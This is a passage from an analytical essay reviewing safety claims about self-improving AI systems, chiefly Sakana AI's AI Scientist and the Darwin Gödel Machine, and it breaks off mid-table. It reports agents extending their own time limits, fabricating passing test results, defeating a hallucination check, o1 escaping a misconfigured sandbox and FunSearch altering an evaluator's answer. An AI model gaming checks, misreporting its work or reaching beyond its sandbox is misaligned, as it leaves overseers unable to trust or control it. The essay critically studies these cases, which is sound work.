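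The criticism of the missing sandbox holds up well, since it depends only on what the researchers admitted. The criticism of their attitude is partly fair. "Bloopers" is a light word for a program that ran out of control, and the paragraph on positive results is as Mowshowitz described it. But the paper also treats safety seriously in places. It says that getting around the experimenter's constraints has "potential implications for AI safety", and it raises the possibility that such a system, given access to a robotic laboratory, could make a dangerous virus. Its discussion of ethics ends by urging machine-learning researchers to make aligning such systems an immediate priority.

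Mowshowitz's interpretation is the weakest part of his account, and in places he described more than the paper did. Lu and colleagues wrote that the system imported unfamiliar libraries, while he wrote that it was "downloading bizarre Python libraries". An import loads a library that is already installed and fails if it is not. He also described the relaunch as the AI creating new instances of itself, but the multiplying processes were copies of an experiment script that trains a small model, not of the agent that wrote the script.

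### nostalgebraist's correction

In the comments under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, one reader copied out the model's explanations from the company's screenshots. The stated purpose of the relaunch was to start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. The explanation for the time limit was that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, and it proposed modifying `experiment.py` to either raise the limit or handle timeouts. The reader compared this to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass without understanding what the test is for. They still thought the behavior was misaligned, because the model had treated a barrier that people had put there as another obstacle to success.

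A commenter called nostalgebraist then checked the claims against Sakana AI's released code. He found that the experiment and its harness, the outer program that runs it, are separate files. Aider repeatedly edits the experiment, `experiment.py`. The harness, `perform_experiments.py`, prompts Aider, runs the edited experiment and stops it if it takes too long. As far as he could tell, the system cannot change the harness and may not even see it.

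The screenshot of the time limit showed an edit to `experiment.py`. The edited code compared the current time with a variable called `og_t0`, which appears in the timing code of the released experiment templates. The timeout code in the harness looks nothing like this. He inferred that an earlier template had its own time limit and that the system had changed that limit. In his view, the system had edited the experiment it was asked to work on, and it was wrong to say that it had edited its own execution script.

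He also found no mention of the time limit in the released prompts, and so no instruction to leave it alone. As he put it, the limit was another part of the code, which the model could change or not, rather than a "rule of the game."

The relaunch had an even simpler explanation. The researchers wrote in the prompt that "we" would run a certain command after each change, meaning that a separate program, the harness, would run it. They added, in capital letters, that the proposed change must use this command format, apparently meaning that the edited script must still work when the harness ran it with that command. The model seems to have thought that its change should run the command itself, so it added a line that did. When the AI saved a terabyte of copies, nostalgebraist thought it had just been "dumb". Wasting storage for no purpose is not the kind of resource acquisition that the theory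 of instrumental convergence describes.

He acknowledged that the screenshots did not match any experiment logs in the released code, so he was reconstructing an earlier version that he could not see. He also acknowledged that the earlier version might have contained a comment telling the model not to change the limit. He asked the developers for clarification on GitHub.

His conclusion about the execution script doesn't depend on every detail of this reconstruction. If the harness enforced the two-hour limit, as it does in the released code, no edit to `experiment.py` could have extended it. If `experiment.py` enforced the limit, the edit would have worked, but the system would have been changing the file that the researchers had told it to change. Either way, the system didn't alter the program that ran it. It also couldn't have escaped a sandbox because, as nostalgebraist pointed out,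 there wasn't one.

A version of the problem remains after the correction. The researchers wanted a faster experiment, but the system received an error message and a request to fix the code. Raising the time limit satisfied that request without making the experiment faster. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues described this kind of gap between what an experimenter wants and the pressure an algorithm actually applies. The episode is a fair, small example of that gap, but poor evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule.

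### Koppel and Alexander

Jimmy Koppel, who also examined the system, reached a similar view of the time limit. Koppel, whom Scott Alexander quotes in the Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, thought the researchers gave their system too much credit. Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so if the error is a timeout, removing the timeout is a predictable answer. This fits the paper's description of the method, in which Lu and colleagues return any failure or timeout to Aider "to fix the code". A reader could have reached Koppel's explanation without opening the software, by comparing that description with the safety passage a few pages later.

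Alexander agreed that the system had "hacked itself" only in the weakest sense, because it was already a coding program and its makers had not tried to stop it from changing its code. He still thought it was "not literally false" to say that it had edited its own code to remove its limitations. On nostalgebraist's account, even this goes too far, because the code belonged to the experiment rather than to the system. Alexander wrote that Koppel was the only person he could find who had looked into the matter in depth, so he had probably not seen the correction on LessWrong.

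He wrote that around 2010, people would have agreed that an AI was dangerous if it lied to users, did things its creators did not want, edited its own code to gain power, or tried to hack its way out of a test. AI systems had since done some version of each, and the details made each case seem boring. He compared this to chess, which stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once a computer won by searching through huge numbers of moves. He suspected that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems try to escape and regards it as a routine problem for cybersecurity staff.

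Alexander's second example differs from the Sakana case because a sandbox existed and the model acted on the system outside it. OpenAI had tested its o1 model by asking it to hack into a protected file, but a setup mistake left the file out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer, got access to the software that managed the sandboxes, and started a new sandbox that contained what it needed. OpenAI called the behavior benign but also said it reflected key elements of instrumental convergence.

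One answer to Alexander's puzzle is to settle in advance what would count. A useful test is whether the system changed something outside the files it had permission to edit, and whether it had been told not to. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the AI Scientist's time limit incident meets neither condition. The o1 incident meets the first. A case from Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which has a language model write programs to solve mathematical problems, meets it more clearly. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, described how the system searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the evaluator would compare with its output, and changed that answer to make it easier to match. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about AI systems that surprised their makers.

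### Who checks an alarming claim?

The LessWrong thread then became an argument about the forum itself. One commenter said they were not very surprised by the errors, because pessimists about AI rarely check arguments for pessimism in public but demand extreme rigor from arguments for optimism. As evidence, they said that roughly the same optimists as usual had marked the fact-checking comments as accurate. They thought a correction by Mowshowitz or another prominent pessimist would have been a sign of healthier debate.

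The user habryka, one of the pessimists the commenter had named, said this was false. He said he had made dozens of similar comments over the years, had strongly upvoted nostalgebraist's, and had started writing a similar one before seeing it. He said he could find at least three examples each for himself and the three others on the list, but would prefer not to spend the time.

Neither side offered much evidence. Settling the question would require samples of both alarming and reassuring claims, and a record of who checked each claim and how soon. The two sides had only one thread, and they interpreted it differently. The thread does show that a correction can appear quickly but reach fewer people than the claim it corrects. Above nostalgebraist's comment, the post still described the AI as "deliberately editing the code" to remove restrictions, and Alexander seems to have missed the comment,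 though he was sympathetic to the deflationary view.

The argument about pessimists also overlooks the source of the claim. Mowshowitz quoted the paper's account of the incidents at length and read it in the most alarming way. But the company that built the system had itself reported that the system modified its own execution script, so people who wanted to believe the story could cite the developers.

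### Two different faults

The dispute confused whether the researchers took proper precautions with whether they described the incidents accurately, but these questions are largely independent. The researchers needed a sandbox even if the incidents had mundane explanations, and using one would not have made their announcement more accurate.

| Incident | Likeliest explanation | What would have limited it |
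|---|---|---|
| The experiment kept relaunching itself | The model misread an unclear instruction about a command | A cap on the number of processes |
| The model tried to extend the time limit | It received a timeout error and a request to fix the code | A limit that the model cannot edit |
| Saved copies filled nearly a terabyte | Careless code | A cap on storage |
| The code imported unfamiliar libraries | Ordinary coding habits, though the researchers give no details | A list of approved libraries and restricted internet access |

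None of the precautions was unusual in 2024. The released code already includes one of them, a time limit set in the harness. If nostalgebraist is right that an earlier version kept a limit in the experiment file, then the developers had moved it somewhere safer. In response to a similar problem, the STOP researchers had instead moved their limits into a description that the model might ignore more easily. Lu and colleagues don't mention moving a limit, although that would have been the most useful part of their safety passage for another group building the same kind of system.

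The announcement's inaccurate description made the system look more dangerous than the evidence supports, which complicates any charge of safety-washing. The paper was more careful, but it still described the edit to the time limit as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints", although the released prompts did not mention any such constraint to the model. The STOP abstract similarly overstated the danger by describing code that bypasses a sandbox, although nobody had run the code.

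Overstating a danger can benefit a company, because a program that schemes for more time sounds cleverer than one that responds to an error message. Sakana AI listed the behavior among the "interesting and unexpected things" that readers could look forward to in its post. This is a reason to distrust the description, but it doesn't prove a motive. The researchers might simply have been impressed to see a new system do things they had not asked for, and safety researchers with no product to promote read the incidents the same way.

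The researchers themselves disclosed that the sandboxing was minimal. This is the most damaging fact in the passage, and Mowshowitz would have had much less to criticise without it, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding the problem. It is also fair to say that they knew what the precautions were, wrote them down for other people, and released the software without building them in. A year later, three of the same researchers did describe sandboxing for their own experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

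### What the authors said later

Lu, Lu and colleagues published a version of the research in *Nature* in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The main text and methods do not mention the relaunch, the terabyte or the attempt to extend the time limit, and they do not describe a sandbox. They do give the time limits, which are 7,200 seconds for each experiment in the original system and one hour in a newer version that works without a template. The newer version runs the model's code immediately in a Python interpreter.

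The safety discussion in the main text covers more topics than it did in 2024, but in less detail. The researchers list dangerous experiments among their ethical concerns, refer readers to the supplementary information, and call for more research to make sure that open-ended AI explores safely. They cite two works for this, including the 2020 essay by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman. They are much more specific about the risk to scientific publishing. They obtained permission from the conference and approval from a university ethics board before submitting AI-written papers to human reviewers, and decided in advance to withdraw any that passed. Sakana AI, announcing the Nature paper, wrote that such systems could help cure all diseases "if done safely".

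A collection by Dharna and colleagues described the incidents again in August 2026. Two of its authors, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, had also worked on The AI Scientist. The story is titled "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", and the statement from the system's researchers repeats the phrase about "modifying and launching its own execution script". It doesn't mention nostalgebraist's explanation, the ambiguous prompt, or the distinction between the experiment file and the harness. It adds one detail, that the model changed the limit from two hours to four. In 2024 the researchers had written that it tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily".

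The account of the precautions has changed as well. According to the authors' statement, The AI Scientist ran its code "within a controlled sandbox" and tried sneaky ways to run for longer despite this. In 2024 they had described minimal direct sandboxing. Both could be true if the researchers ran software with few internal protections on an isolated machine. But then it is hard to see why they blamed the incidents on the lack of sandboxing, or why the company wrote that sandboxing could mitigate them. Whatever isolation existed did not stop a script from launching copies of itself or a disk from filling up.

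The newer version makes the researchers look more careful and the system more cunning, because the system now gets around a sandbox that the original paper barely claimed existed. Dharna and colleagues write that one purpose of their collection was to verify the historical accuracy of such stories. The obvious document to check for this one was the 2024 paper, which two of them co-wrote.

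## 2025: the Darwin Gödel Machine's safety claims checked against its own paper

Three of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, later worked with Jenny Zhang and Shengran Hu on a system that does edit its own scaffold. Their paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), reported large gains on coding tests. This time they listed precautions in the abstract and wrote a section headed "Safety Discussion", with specific claims about isolation, monitoring, scope and the agents' behavior. The appendices contain enough detail to check most of these claims.

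### How the system works

The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. "Darwin" refers to their practice of keeping many variants at once.

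A run starts with a single agent, made up of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running shell commands, a tool for viewing and overwriting files, and the Python code that connects them. Every later agent that still works goes into an archive. In each round the outer program picks a parent from the archive at random, with weights that favor agents with high scores and few working offspring:

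w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth (0.047). Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to become parents. So the search keeps returning to mediocre agents that a simpler method would discard.

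OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one improvement in the style of a bug report. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents go on to another 140. The outer program discards children that do not run or can no longer edit files.

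Both benchmarks are public. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real bugs in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot tests them on programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. These 2025 results came from models released in 2024 and early 2025. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and to write several solutions and choose among them.

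Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, so that no improvement could help with later ones. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained came without self-improvement in the strict sense. The other 11 are the evidence that better agents are also better at improving agents. This is more direct evidence of recursion than the STOP researchers had, but it depends on one expensive run of each kind.

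On Polyglot, the small sample of tasks used to select agents overstated their improvement. The score on that sample rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the same best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. Close to a third of the apparent gain disappeared outside the sample. This is ordinary overfitting, which selecting on a score produces even when no agent tries to cheat.

### What the safety section claims

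Most of the claims in Section 5 hold up in a limited sense, and the limits matter more than the wording suggests.

| Claim in Section 5 | What Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run and modify themselves only in isolated sandboxes | The code needs container software to run, and an ethics statement mentions "limited network access" | Credible, but with no reported test of the isolation |
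| The scope is narrow: coding benchmarks and the agent's own code | Cost explains the fixed search loop and the unchanged model | True of these experiments, but nothing commits anyone to keep it |
| The researchers monitor performance and code changes, and the archive makes changes traceable | Evaluation of changes ran "without any human intervention" | Supports review after the fact, with no approval beforehand |
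| No evidence of harmful or malicious behavior | In a case study, an agent defeated a check on its behavior | Defensible word for word, but incomplete |

### Human oversight without human intervention

In the May 2025 abstract, Zhang and colleagues give "sandboxing, human oversight" as examples of their precautions. Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, uses the phrase "under human supervision". In Appendix J of the later conference version, however, the researchers write that the system evaluates its proposed changes "without any human intervention", though a reader could easily take the earlier phrases to mean that someone approved each change before the system built on it. In the appendix on cost, they count the lack of human intervention as an advantage, because other leading coding agents need teams of expensive engineers.

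The two statements are compatible if "oversight" means watching. In Section 5 the researchers say they "actively monitor agent performance and code changes", and that the archive provides a lineage of changes for review. Someone who watches a run can presumably stop it. But the abstract is the part most people read, and "human oversight" there suggests stronger control than monitoring.

The monitoring claim is believable, at least for the code. Eighty new agents in two weeks is about six a day, and each differs from its parent by one set of edits, so one person could read them all. The records of what the agents did would be harder to review. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 agents (51.3%) kept the ability to edit code. If those 41 attempted 60 tasks each and the other 39 attempted ten, the run produced about 2,850 task records, not counting the longest tests, and each record can run to many pages.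 In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen argues that automated research will generate information too fast and in too great a volume for people to oversee. He is writing about AI research in general, not this system, but even this small academic experiment probably produced more than its five authors could read closely.

Part of the worst behavior the researchers found was visible only in those records, because an agent's code can look harmless while the model running inside it invents test results.

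The archive is also an incomplete safety record, because the system discards agents that fail the basic test, and nearly half did. Broken agents are probably more likely than working ones to have done something strange. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing all the model outputs from the paper's experiments, which are linked in the README for the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code. A patient outsider could use them to check the claims about behavior. This provides better accountability than mentioning "oversight" in an abstract, but only after the fact.

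The paper would have been more convincing if Section 5 had specified how often the reviewers looked, what they looked for, and what would have made them stop a run. Nobody intervened, so the experiments never tested whether the monitoring would have led to a decision.

### A narrow scope, for reasons of cost

Zhang and colleagues count the system's narrow scope as a safeguard. Self-improvement is "currently confined" to raising scores on coding benchmarks by changing the agent's own Python code. Most of the restriction comes from keeping the language model fixed and preventing the agent from editing the outer program that selects parents and decides which children survive.

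The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives reasons other than safety for both limits elsewhere. According to the introduction, agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train the underlying model, but that training is "computationally intensive" and would add complexity. Appendix J attributes the fixed outer program to a "limited computational budget".

A limit can protect people whatever the motive behind it. An agent that cannot change the selection rule cannot rewrite it to favor itself, and this is probably the design's most important safety property. But a limit that exists because of cost is likely to be removed when the cost falls. Zhang and colleagues describe letting the system retrain its own model as "an exciting future direction", and letting it edit the outer program as a promising one. They require that the safety concerns be "carefully navigated", but they don't say what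 evidence would satisfy this condition. Sakana AI has since listed the system among the groundwork for its research on recursive self-improvement in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*.

Keeping the model fixed also limits the system less than it appears to. To check that the improvements were general, the researchers took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The gain from the scaffold was larger with the newer model (40.5 points) than with the model used in the run (30 points). On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only slightly higher than the original with the newer model, 36.8% against 35.6%.

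The SWE-bench result suggests that gains from scaffolds add to gains from models instead of replacing them, which weakens the STOP researchers' defense. An old scaffold made a stronger model much better at the task, and the researchers released the code, so anyone can try it with newer models. Section 5 also cites "the current limitations of frontier" models as one reason that the work stays within safe boundaries. Those were the limitations of early 2025 models, and the method will still be usable as models improve.

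Coding isn't an especially narrow domain either. The first agent could already run arbitrary shell commands, and an agent that gets better at writing software also gets better at most of what a computer can do.

### Does the sandbox answer the critics of 2024?

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox, as Zvi Mowshowitz had demanded after The AI Scientist. The set-up instructions for their code begin with a check that Docker, a common program for running software in containers, works. Each execution also has a time limit, which addresses the runaway processes of 2024. Section 5 does not mention a cap on storage, the other resource that The AI Scientist used up, or explain whether the agent could edit the time limit.

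Network access is less clear, because the accounts differ. Sakana AI describes "strict limits on access to the web", while the phrase in the conference version's ethics statement is "limited network access". In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, technology writer Matthew Hutson reports that the agents had no access to "the Internet or an operating system". The operating system claim can't be literally true, since the agent's main tool runs shell commands. Complete isolation from the internet is also unlikely, because the agent's own code has to contact Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers each time it calls a model.

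The model's tool description includes the sentence "You don't have access to the internet via this tool" and says the model can install common packages from a mirror, a local copy of a public library. These instructions set the model's expectations but don't block anything themselves. The real arrangement was probably a container with a few open connections, which is a sensible precaution and much better than what the same researchers had in 2024. To copy it, another group would need to know which connections were open.

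Zhang and colleagues also did not report any measurement of the sandbox, such as how often an agent tried to reach something outside its container. They had saved all the logs, so searching them for such attempts would have cost little compared with a $22,000 run.

Some of the 2024 criticism was about the researchers' attitude, which has plainly changed. They had presented The AI Scientist's mishaps partly as entertainment. In 2025 they describe an agent's cheating soberly, connect it to earlier research on reward hacking, and write in the announcement that "more work is needed" to prevent it. But the precautions still protect only the people who follow them. In the README, the researchers warn that the generated code "may still behave destructively" and that users accept the risks. Anders Sandberg worried in 2024 that researchers would get used to building for capability first, and one well-run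 container cannot show whether that is happening.

### "Never unsafe"

In Appendix I of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues write, citing Section 5, that they are confident their work "was never unsafe", though scaled-up versions could be. One sentence earlier, they call for all of society to discuss "the complicated question of what exactly counts as safe AI", and it is hard to be sure that something was never unsafe while the meaning of "safe" remains open.

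They probably mean only that nothing in these experiments could have done serious harm, which is likely true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a commercial model that many programmers already used to write and run code, often with less isolation. Running it in a container to improve a bug-fixing tool added little immediate danger.

But this is an argument from what people already knew about the model, and the experiments add little to it. Even if a careful review had found no dangerous behavior in any of the 80 agents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% at 95% confidence. That figure also assumes independent samples, and agents that descend from one another are not independent. The claim needs other evidence. The researchers could have described the worst thing an agent in that container could plausibly do, asked someone to try to break out of it, reported what the logs contained, and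 invited someone outside the project to look.

Zhang, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that the team was "really surprised that the coding agent could write such complicated code by itself", in a passage quoted on Slashdot. The surprise was pleasant and concerned ordinary programming, but it is still a reason for caution. Confidence that a system was safe throughout depends on having predicted what it could do, and these agents did more than the team had predicted.

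The README is better calibrated than the appendix. In the README, the researchers call overtly malicious actions "highly unlikely" with the current settings and models, but add that the code might still be destructive because of limits in the models' ability or alignment. A similar statement would have been accurate in the paper and would not have weakened it.

### The hallucination case study

The most informative safety evidence is in an appendix about a fault in the underlying model. When Claude's context (the text it has to take into account) became very long, it sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote out an imaginary call and result instead. In the paper's example, it reports that six unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) all passed, though it had run none of them.

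Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could fix this. They kept the main set-up but replaced the score. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point per task if its records contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2. The run lasted 150 iterations.

One agent scored 1.67 (5 of 6 possible points). Its ancestors had first improved how they recorded tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool result when no tool had run. The researchers say it addressed the problem "to some extent". Deleting an invented result keeps the agent from relying on it later, but the model still invents results. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 by defeating the check instead of solving the problem, against explicit instructions.

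Three tasks are very few. The researchers reason that if an agent invents tool use on one task, it will probably do so on others, so three are enough for a reliable signal. That works for an agent that does it constantly, but one that did it on one task in five would show no invented tool use across three tasks about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Across 150 agents, a few could appear to have stopped by luck alone, and the paper doesn't retest the agent that scored 1.67 on a larger set.

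Another of their observations could be the most useful thing in the appendix. They hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because they found that cheating "occurs more frequently" when agents can see them. They must therefore have run the experiment, or something like it, with the functions visible, but they give no rate of cheating for either condition. Every group building such a system will face the question of how much hiding the functions reduces cheating, and those two rates would have helped to answer it.

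The disclosure still deserves credit. Zhang and colleagues could have reported only the partial success, but they also printed the change that the cheating agent had made. Sakana AI described the incident in its announcement, with a figure, where people who don't read appendices could see it.

The company attributed the discovery to the archive, which "allows us to quickly catch such undesirable behaviors". This is partly true, because a person can read the change and see what it does. But the agent also had a perfect score after only two modifications, which was suspicious in itself, like the impossible accuracy in STOP. A subtler trick would have been easier to miss, and neither Zhang and colleagues' paper nor the announcement describes a search for one.

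### "No evidence of harmful or malicious behavior"

The case study also tests the strongest empirical claim in Section 5, that the researchers "found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the generated agents". Read strictly, the claim holds, because the agent that beat the check harmed nobody and it is unclear whether a program that edits itself to raise a score is malicious.

In Section 5, the researchers warn that changes made only to raise a score might introduce behavior "misaligned with human intentions". Their own appendix contains an example, in which an agent cheated on the safety experiment. Yet Section 5 mentions this case study only under the potential benefits of self-improvement, as a preliminary investigation of how the system could develop countermeasures to hallucination. A reader who stops there learns that self-improvement may help with safety and that nothing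 harmful turned up, but not that the cheating occurred.

At least one summary reproduced this effect. On the Hugging Face page for *Darwin Godel Machine*, a commenter summarizing the paper wrote "No harmful behavior was observed" under safety and listed the cheating immediately below, under a separate heading, without connecting the two.

Sakana AI's announcement makes a stronger claim than the paper in one place. According to Section 5 of the paper, the self-modifications "have been primarily focused on improving coding capabilities". According to the announcement, the researchers' reviews show modifications "focused solely" on those capabilities. A few paragraphs later, the company describes the agent that cheated. That run had a different goal, so the claim might refer only to the main experiments, but the company doesn't say so.

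The announcement also exaggerates in the opposite direction, much as the one in 2024 did. Sakana AI presents the invented test results as a case in which the system "hacked its reward function". They were not reward hacking in the main experiments, because the score came from running the benchmark's own tests on the agent's finished code, not from what the agent wrote about its tests. By the company's account, the agent took the invented results as evidence that its changes worked, which would tend to lower its score. The researchers correctly used the label for the agent that defeated the check in the case study, but using it for the invented results too makes an unreliable model sound like a scheming one.

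Cheating could also have entered the main experiments through the bug reports. To write them, o1 received the benchmark's private tests, which the coding agents never saw while they worked, so it could in principle have passed hints into an agent's code. The STOP researchers had avoided this by hiding the tasks from the model that proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues, who raise the possibility themselves, instructed o1 to propose only general improvements. They found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and changes by hand.

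They also argue that the improvements carried over to other models. This is weaker support than it seems, because an answer stored in the scaffold would help any model attempting the same task. According to the Hugging Face summary, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. This is a better argument because hidden answers to SWE-bench tasks could not have helped on Polyglot.

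### From the May version to the conference version

*Darwin Gödel Machine* first appeared in May 2025 and was later on the program of ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The account of the case study barely changed in between, and it still covered three tasks. The researchers corrected a typo that said an agent "presents" hallucinations instead of "prevents" them, and they explained that higher scores were better.

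The safety additions in the conference version are all text. That version has an ethics statement, an appendix with the words "never unsafe", and another appendix that describes evaluation without human intervention. The main text of the May version does not refer to either appendix, so both probably date from the revision. The first appendix makes the safety claim stronger, but the second makes it clearer how little people did during a run.

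The new experiments measured performance. A version that always chose the best agent as the parent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% on the sample, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those three runs cost far less than one on SWE-bench, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot and $350 on SWE-bench. Repeating the case study with 30 tasks, or with the check visible for comparison, would have been a similar addition. The researchers had months to do it, and presumably nobody required it.

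### How people responded

Fortune (2025) discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine alongside a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Most of the direct criticism came from programmers and bloggers, and much of it relied on secondary accounts.

The longest discussion was a Hacker News thread, *A deep dive into self-improving AI and the Darwin-Gödel Machine*, which linked to Suwandi's explainer *AI That Can Improve Itself* instead of the paper. A commenter called xianshou described the faked test logs as "textbook reward hacking" that "emerged spontaneously from the self-modification process". Both claims are doubtful, because the logs did not feed the main score and Zhang and colleagues trace the behavior to Claude's handling of long contexts. Another commenter said they had seen a later Claude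 model do the same thing in ordinary use, and suggested that a real tool call and a written record of one look almost identical to such a model.

Another Hacker News commenter, who admitted not having read the paper, asked why anyone would feed logs the agent had produced into its score when they could check its work from outside the sandbox. The researchers did check from outside in the main experiments, but the commenter was right about the design weakness in the case study. A Slashdot reader was ruder, calling it embarrassing that the tool under study could alter the means of studying it.

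Near the end of their discussion of benefits in Section 5, Zhang and colleagues suggest that future research on keeping safety rules in place could build an unmodifiable part of the system that evaluates the rest and can halt it. The main experiments already had the evaluating half, in the fixed outer program and the external tests, and produced no reported cheating. In the case study, the check depended on something the agent could alter, and an agent got around it. That contrast is decent evidence for the idea, even from a single run, but the researchers don't point this out.

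A European commenter in the same thread doubted that anyone could prove such a system complies with the EU's AI Act, since they would have to show that it won't evolve into something problematic. Another thought the act gives companies a good deal of freedom to evaluate themselves. Neither claimed expertise, and the question might apply differently to a research prototype, but the doubt is fair for any product that keeps changing after its assessment.

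The most hostile response came from Davi Ottenheimer, a computer-security specialist who writes the blog flyingpenguin. In *Darwin AI Ward*, he cites the philosopher Mary Wollstonecraft's argument that learning needs independent challenge, and says the system lacks it. He charges that the system judges its own success, is "one system talking to itself", can fake its own test results, and optimises for performance instead of ethical behavior. He also compares the design to white nationalism, which does not support his argument.

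His post draws on the company's announcement and does not discuss Section 5. His charge that the system judges itself is wrong about the main results, because other people wrote the benchmarks and the agents could not change the selection rule. It was also not strictly a single system, since a model from another company diagnosed the failures. He writes that the researchers documented the failures "while calling them features", but they call the cheating undesirable in the announcement. He is right that the score measured only performance, and Zhang and colleagues concede that such a loop could amplify misalignment if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety. His complaint about external accountability is also reasonable if applied to the people instead of the program, because the five authors chose the precautions, judged whether they had worked, and wrote up the conclusion.

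Several posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as evidence that self-modifying agents had arrived, then proposed their own ways to contain such agents. The posts are more a record of how people who worry about AI risk received the paper than an assessment of it.

Established safety researchers do not seem to have scrutinized the safety section. Nobody appears to have compared the released code with the paper's claims, as nostalgebraist did for The AI Scientist, although this time the logs were also available. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) called for oversight that adapts as such systems change, but it was written months before the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and Zhang and colleagues cite it. One reason for the lack of scrutiny may be that the system ran in a sandbox, which ruled out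 the easiest criticism. Readers can spot a missing precaution from one sentence, but they would need an afternoon with the appendices to check whether "human oversight" means approval or monitoring.

The researchers don't appear to have answered any of these critics directly. An account called "hardmaru", a name that Sakana AI co-founder David Ha uses publicly, submitted the explainer to Hacker News, but no comment in the thread is recognisably a reply from the team. Clune later defended the research in general in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, arguing that someone will build such systems anyway and that it is better to try to make it go well.

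## 2023 to 2026: what other self-improvement papers said about risk

One defense of the safety sections in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* and *Darwin Gödel Machine* is that they set a precedent. If they did, later researchers, including those outside the original groups, should have copied the useful parts and improved on them. Papers that build directly on the Darwin Gödel Machine are the best place to look, because the researchers behind them evidently knew it. In those papers, sandboxing mostly caught on and a paragraph of warning text was copied word for word from one code release to the next, but measuring a danger did not catch on.

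### How much of itself an agent could change

The systems gained more freedom over these years. *Promptbreeder* (2023), by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, appeared shortly before STOP, so it could not have followed STOP's example. It evolves prompts for a task along with "mutation-prompts", which tell the model how to alter the task prompts. Because the mutation-prompts also evolve, the method improves how it improves prompts, but only by changing text.

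In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a model write new agents as programs, but the agent doing the writing stayed the same. In *Gödel Agent* (2024), Xunjian Yin and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own logic. They looked forward to a paradigm in which "LLMs, rather than human-designed constraints, define the capabilities of AI systems". They appear to mean design choices that hold an agent back, but a limit on computing time is also a human-designed constraint.

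The paper's limitations section describes a problem that matters for safety, although it presents the problem as a limit on performance. An agent that makes itself more complex may need far more intelligence to understand its own code, and it could lose the ability to improve itself. If an agent can no longer follow its own code, the people supervising it probably can't either.

In 2025, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues presented a self-improving coding agent that edits its own source code. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) groups it with Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and points out that the three systems' benchmark gains do not by themselves establish safety.

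### Three successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Three papers from 2026 show how later researchers responded to the Darwin Gödel Machine's example. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents learn from one another's histories. Its six authors were all at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and none had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the procedure that writes changes to the agent can itself be changed. Two of its eight authors, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the new project was largely Meta's. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hyperagents idea to develop optimization software.

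| | *Group-Evolving Agents* | *Hyperagents* | *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents can change | Their own code, using other agents' records | Their own code, including the part that writes changes | Their own instructions and the software they develop |
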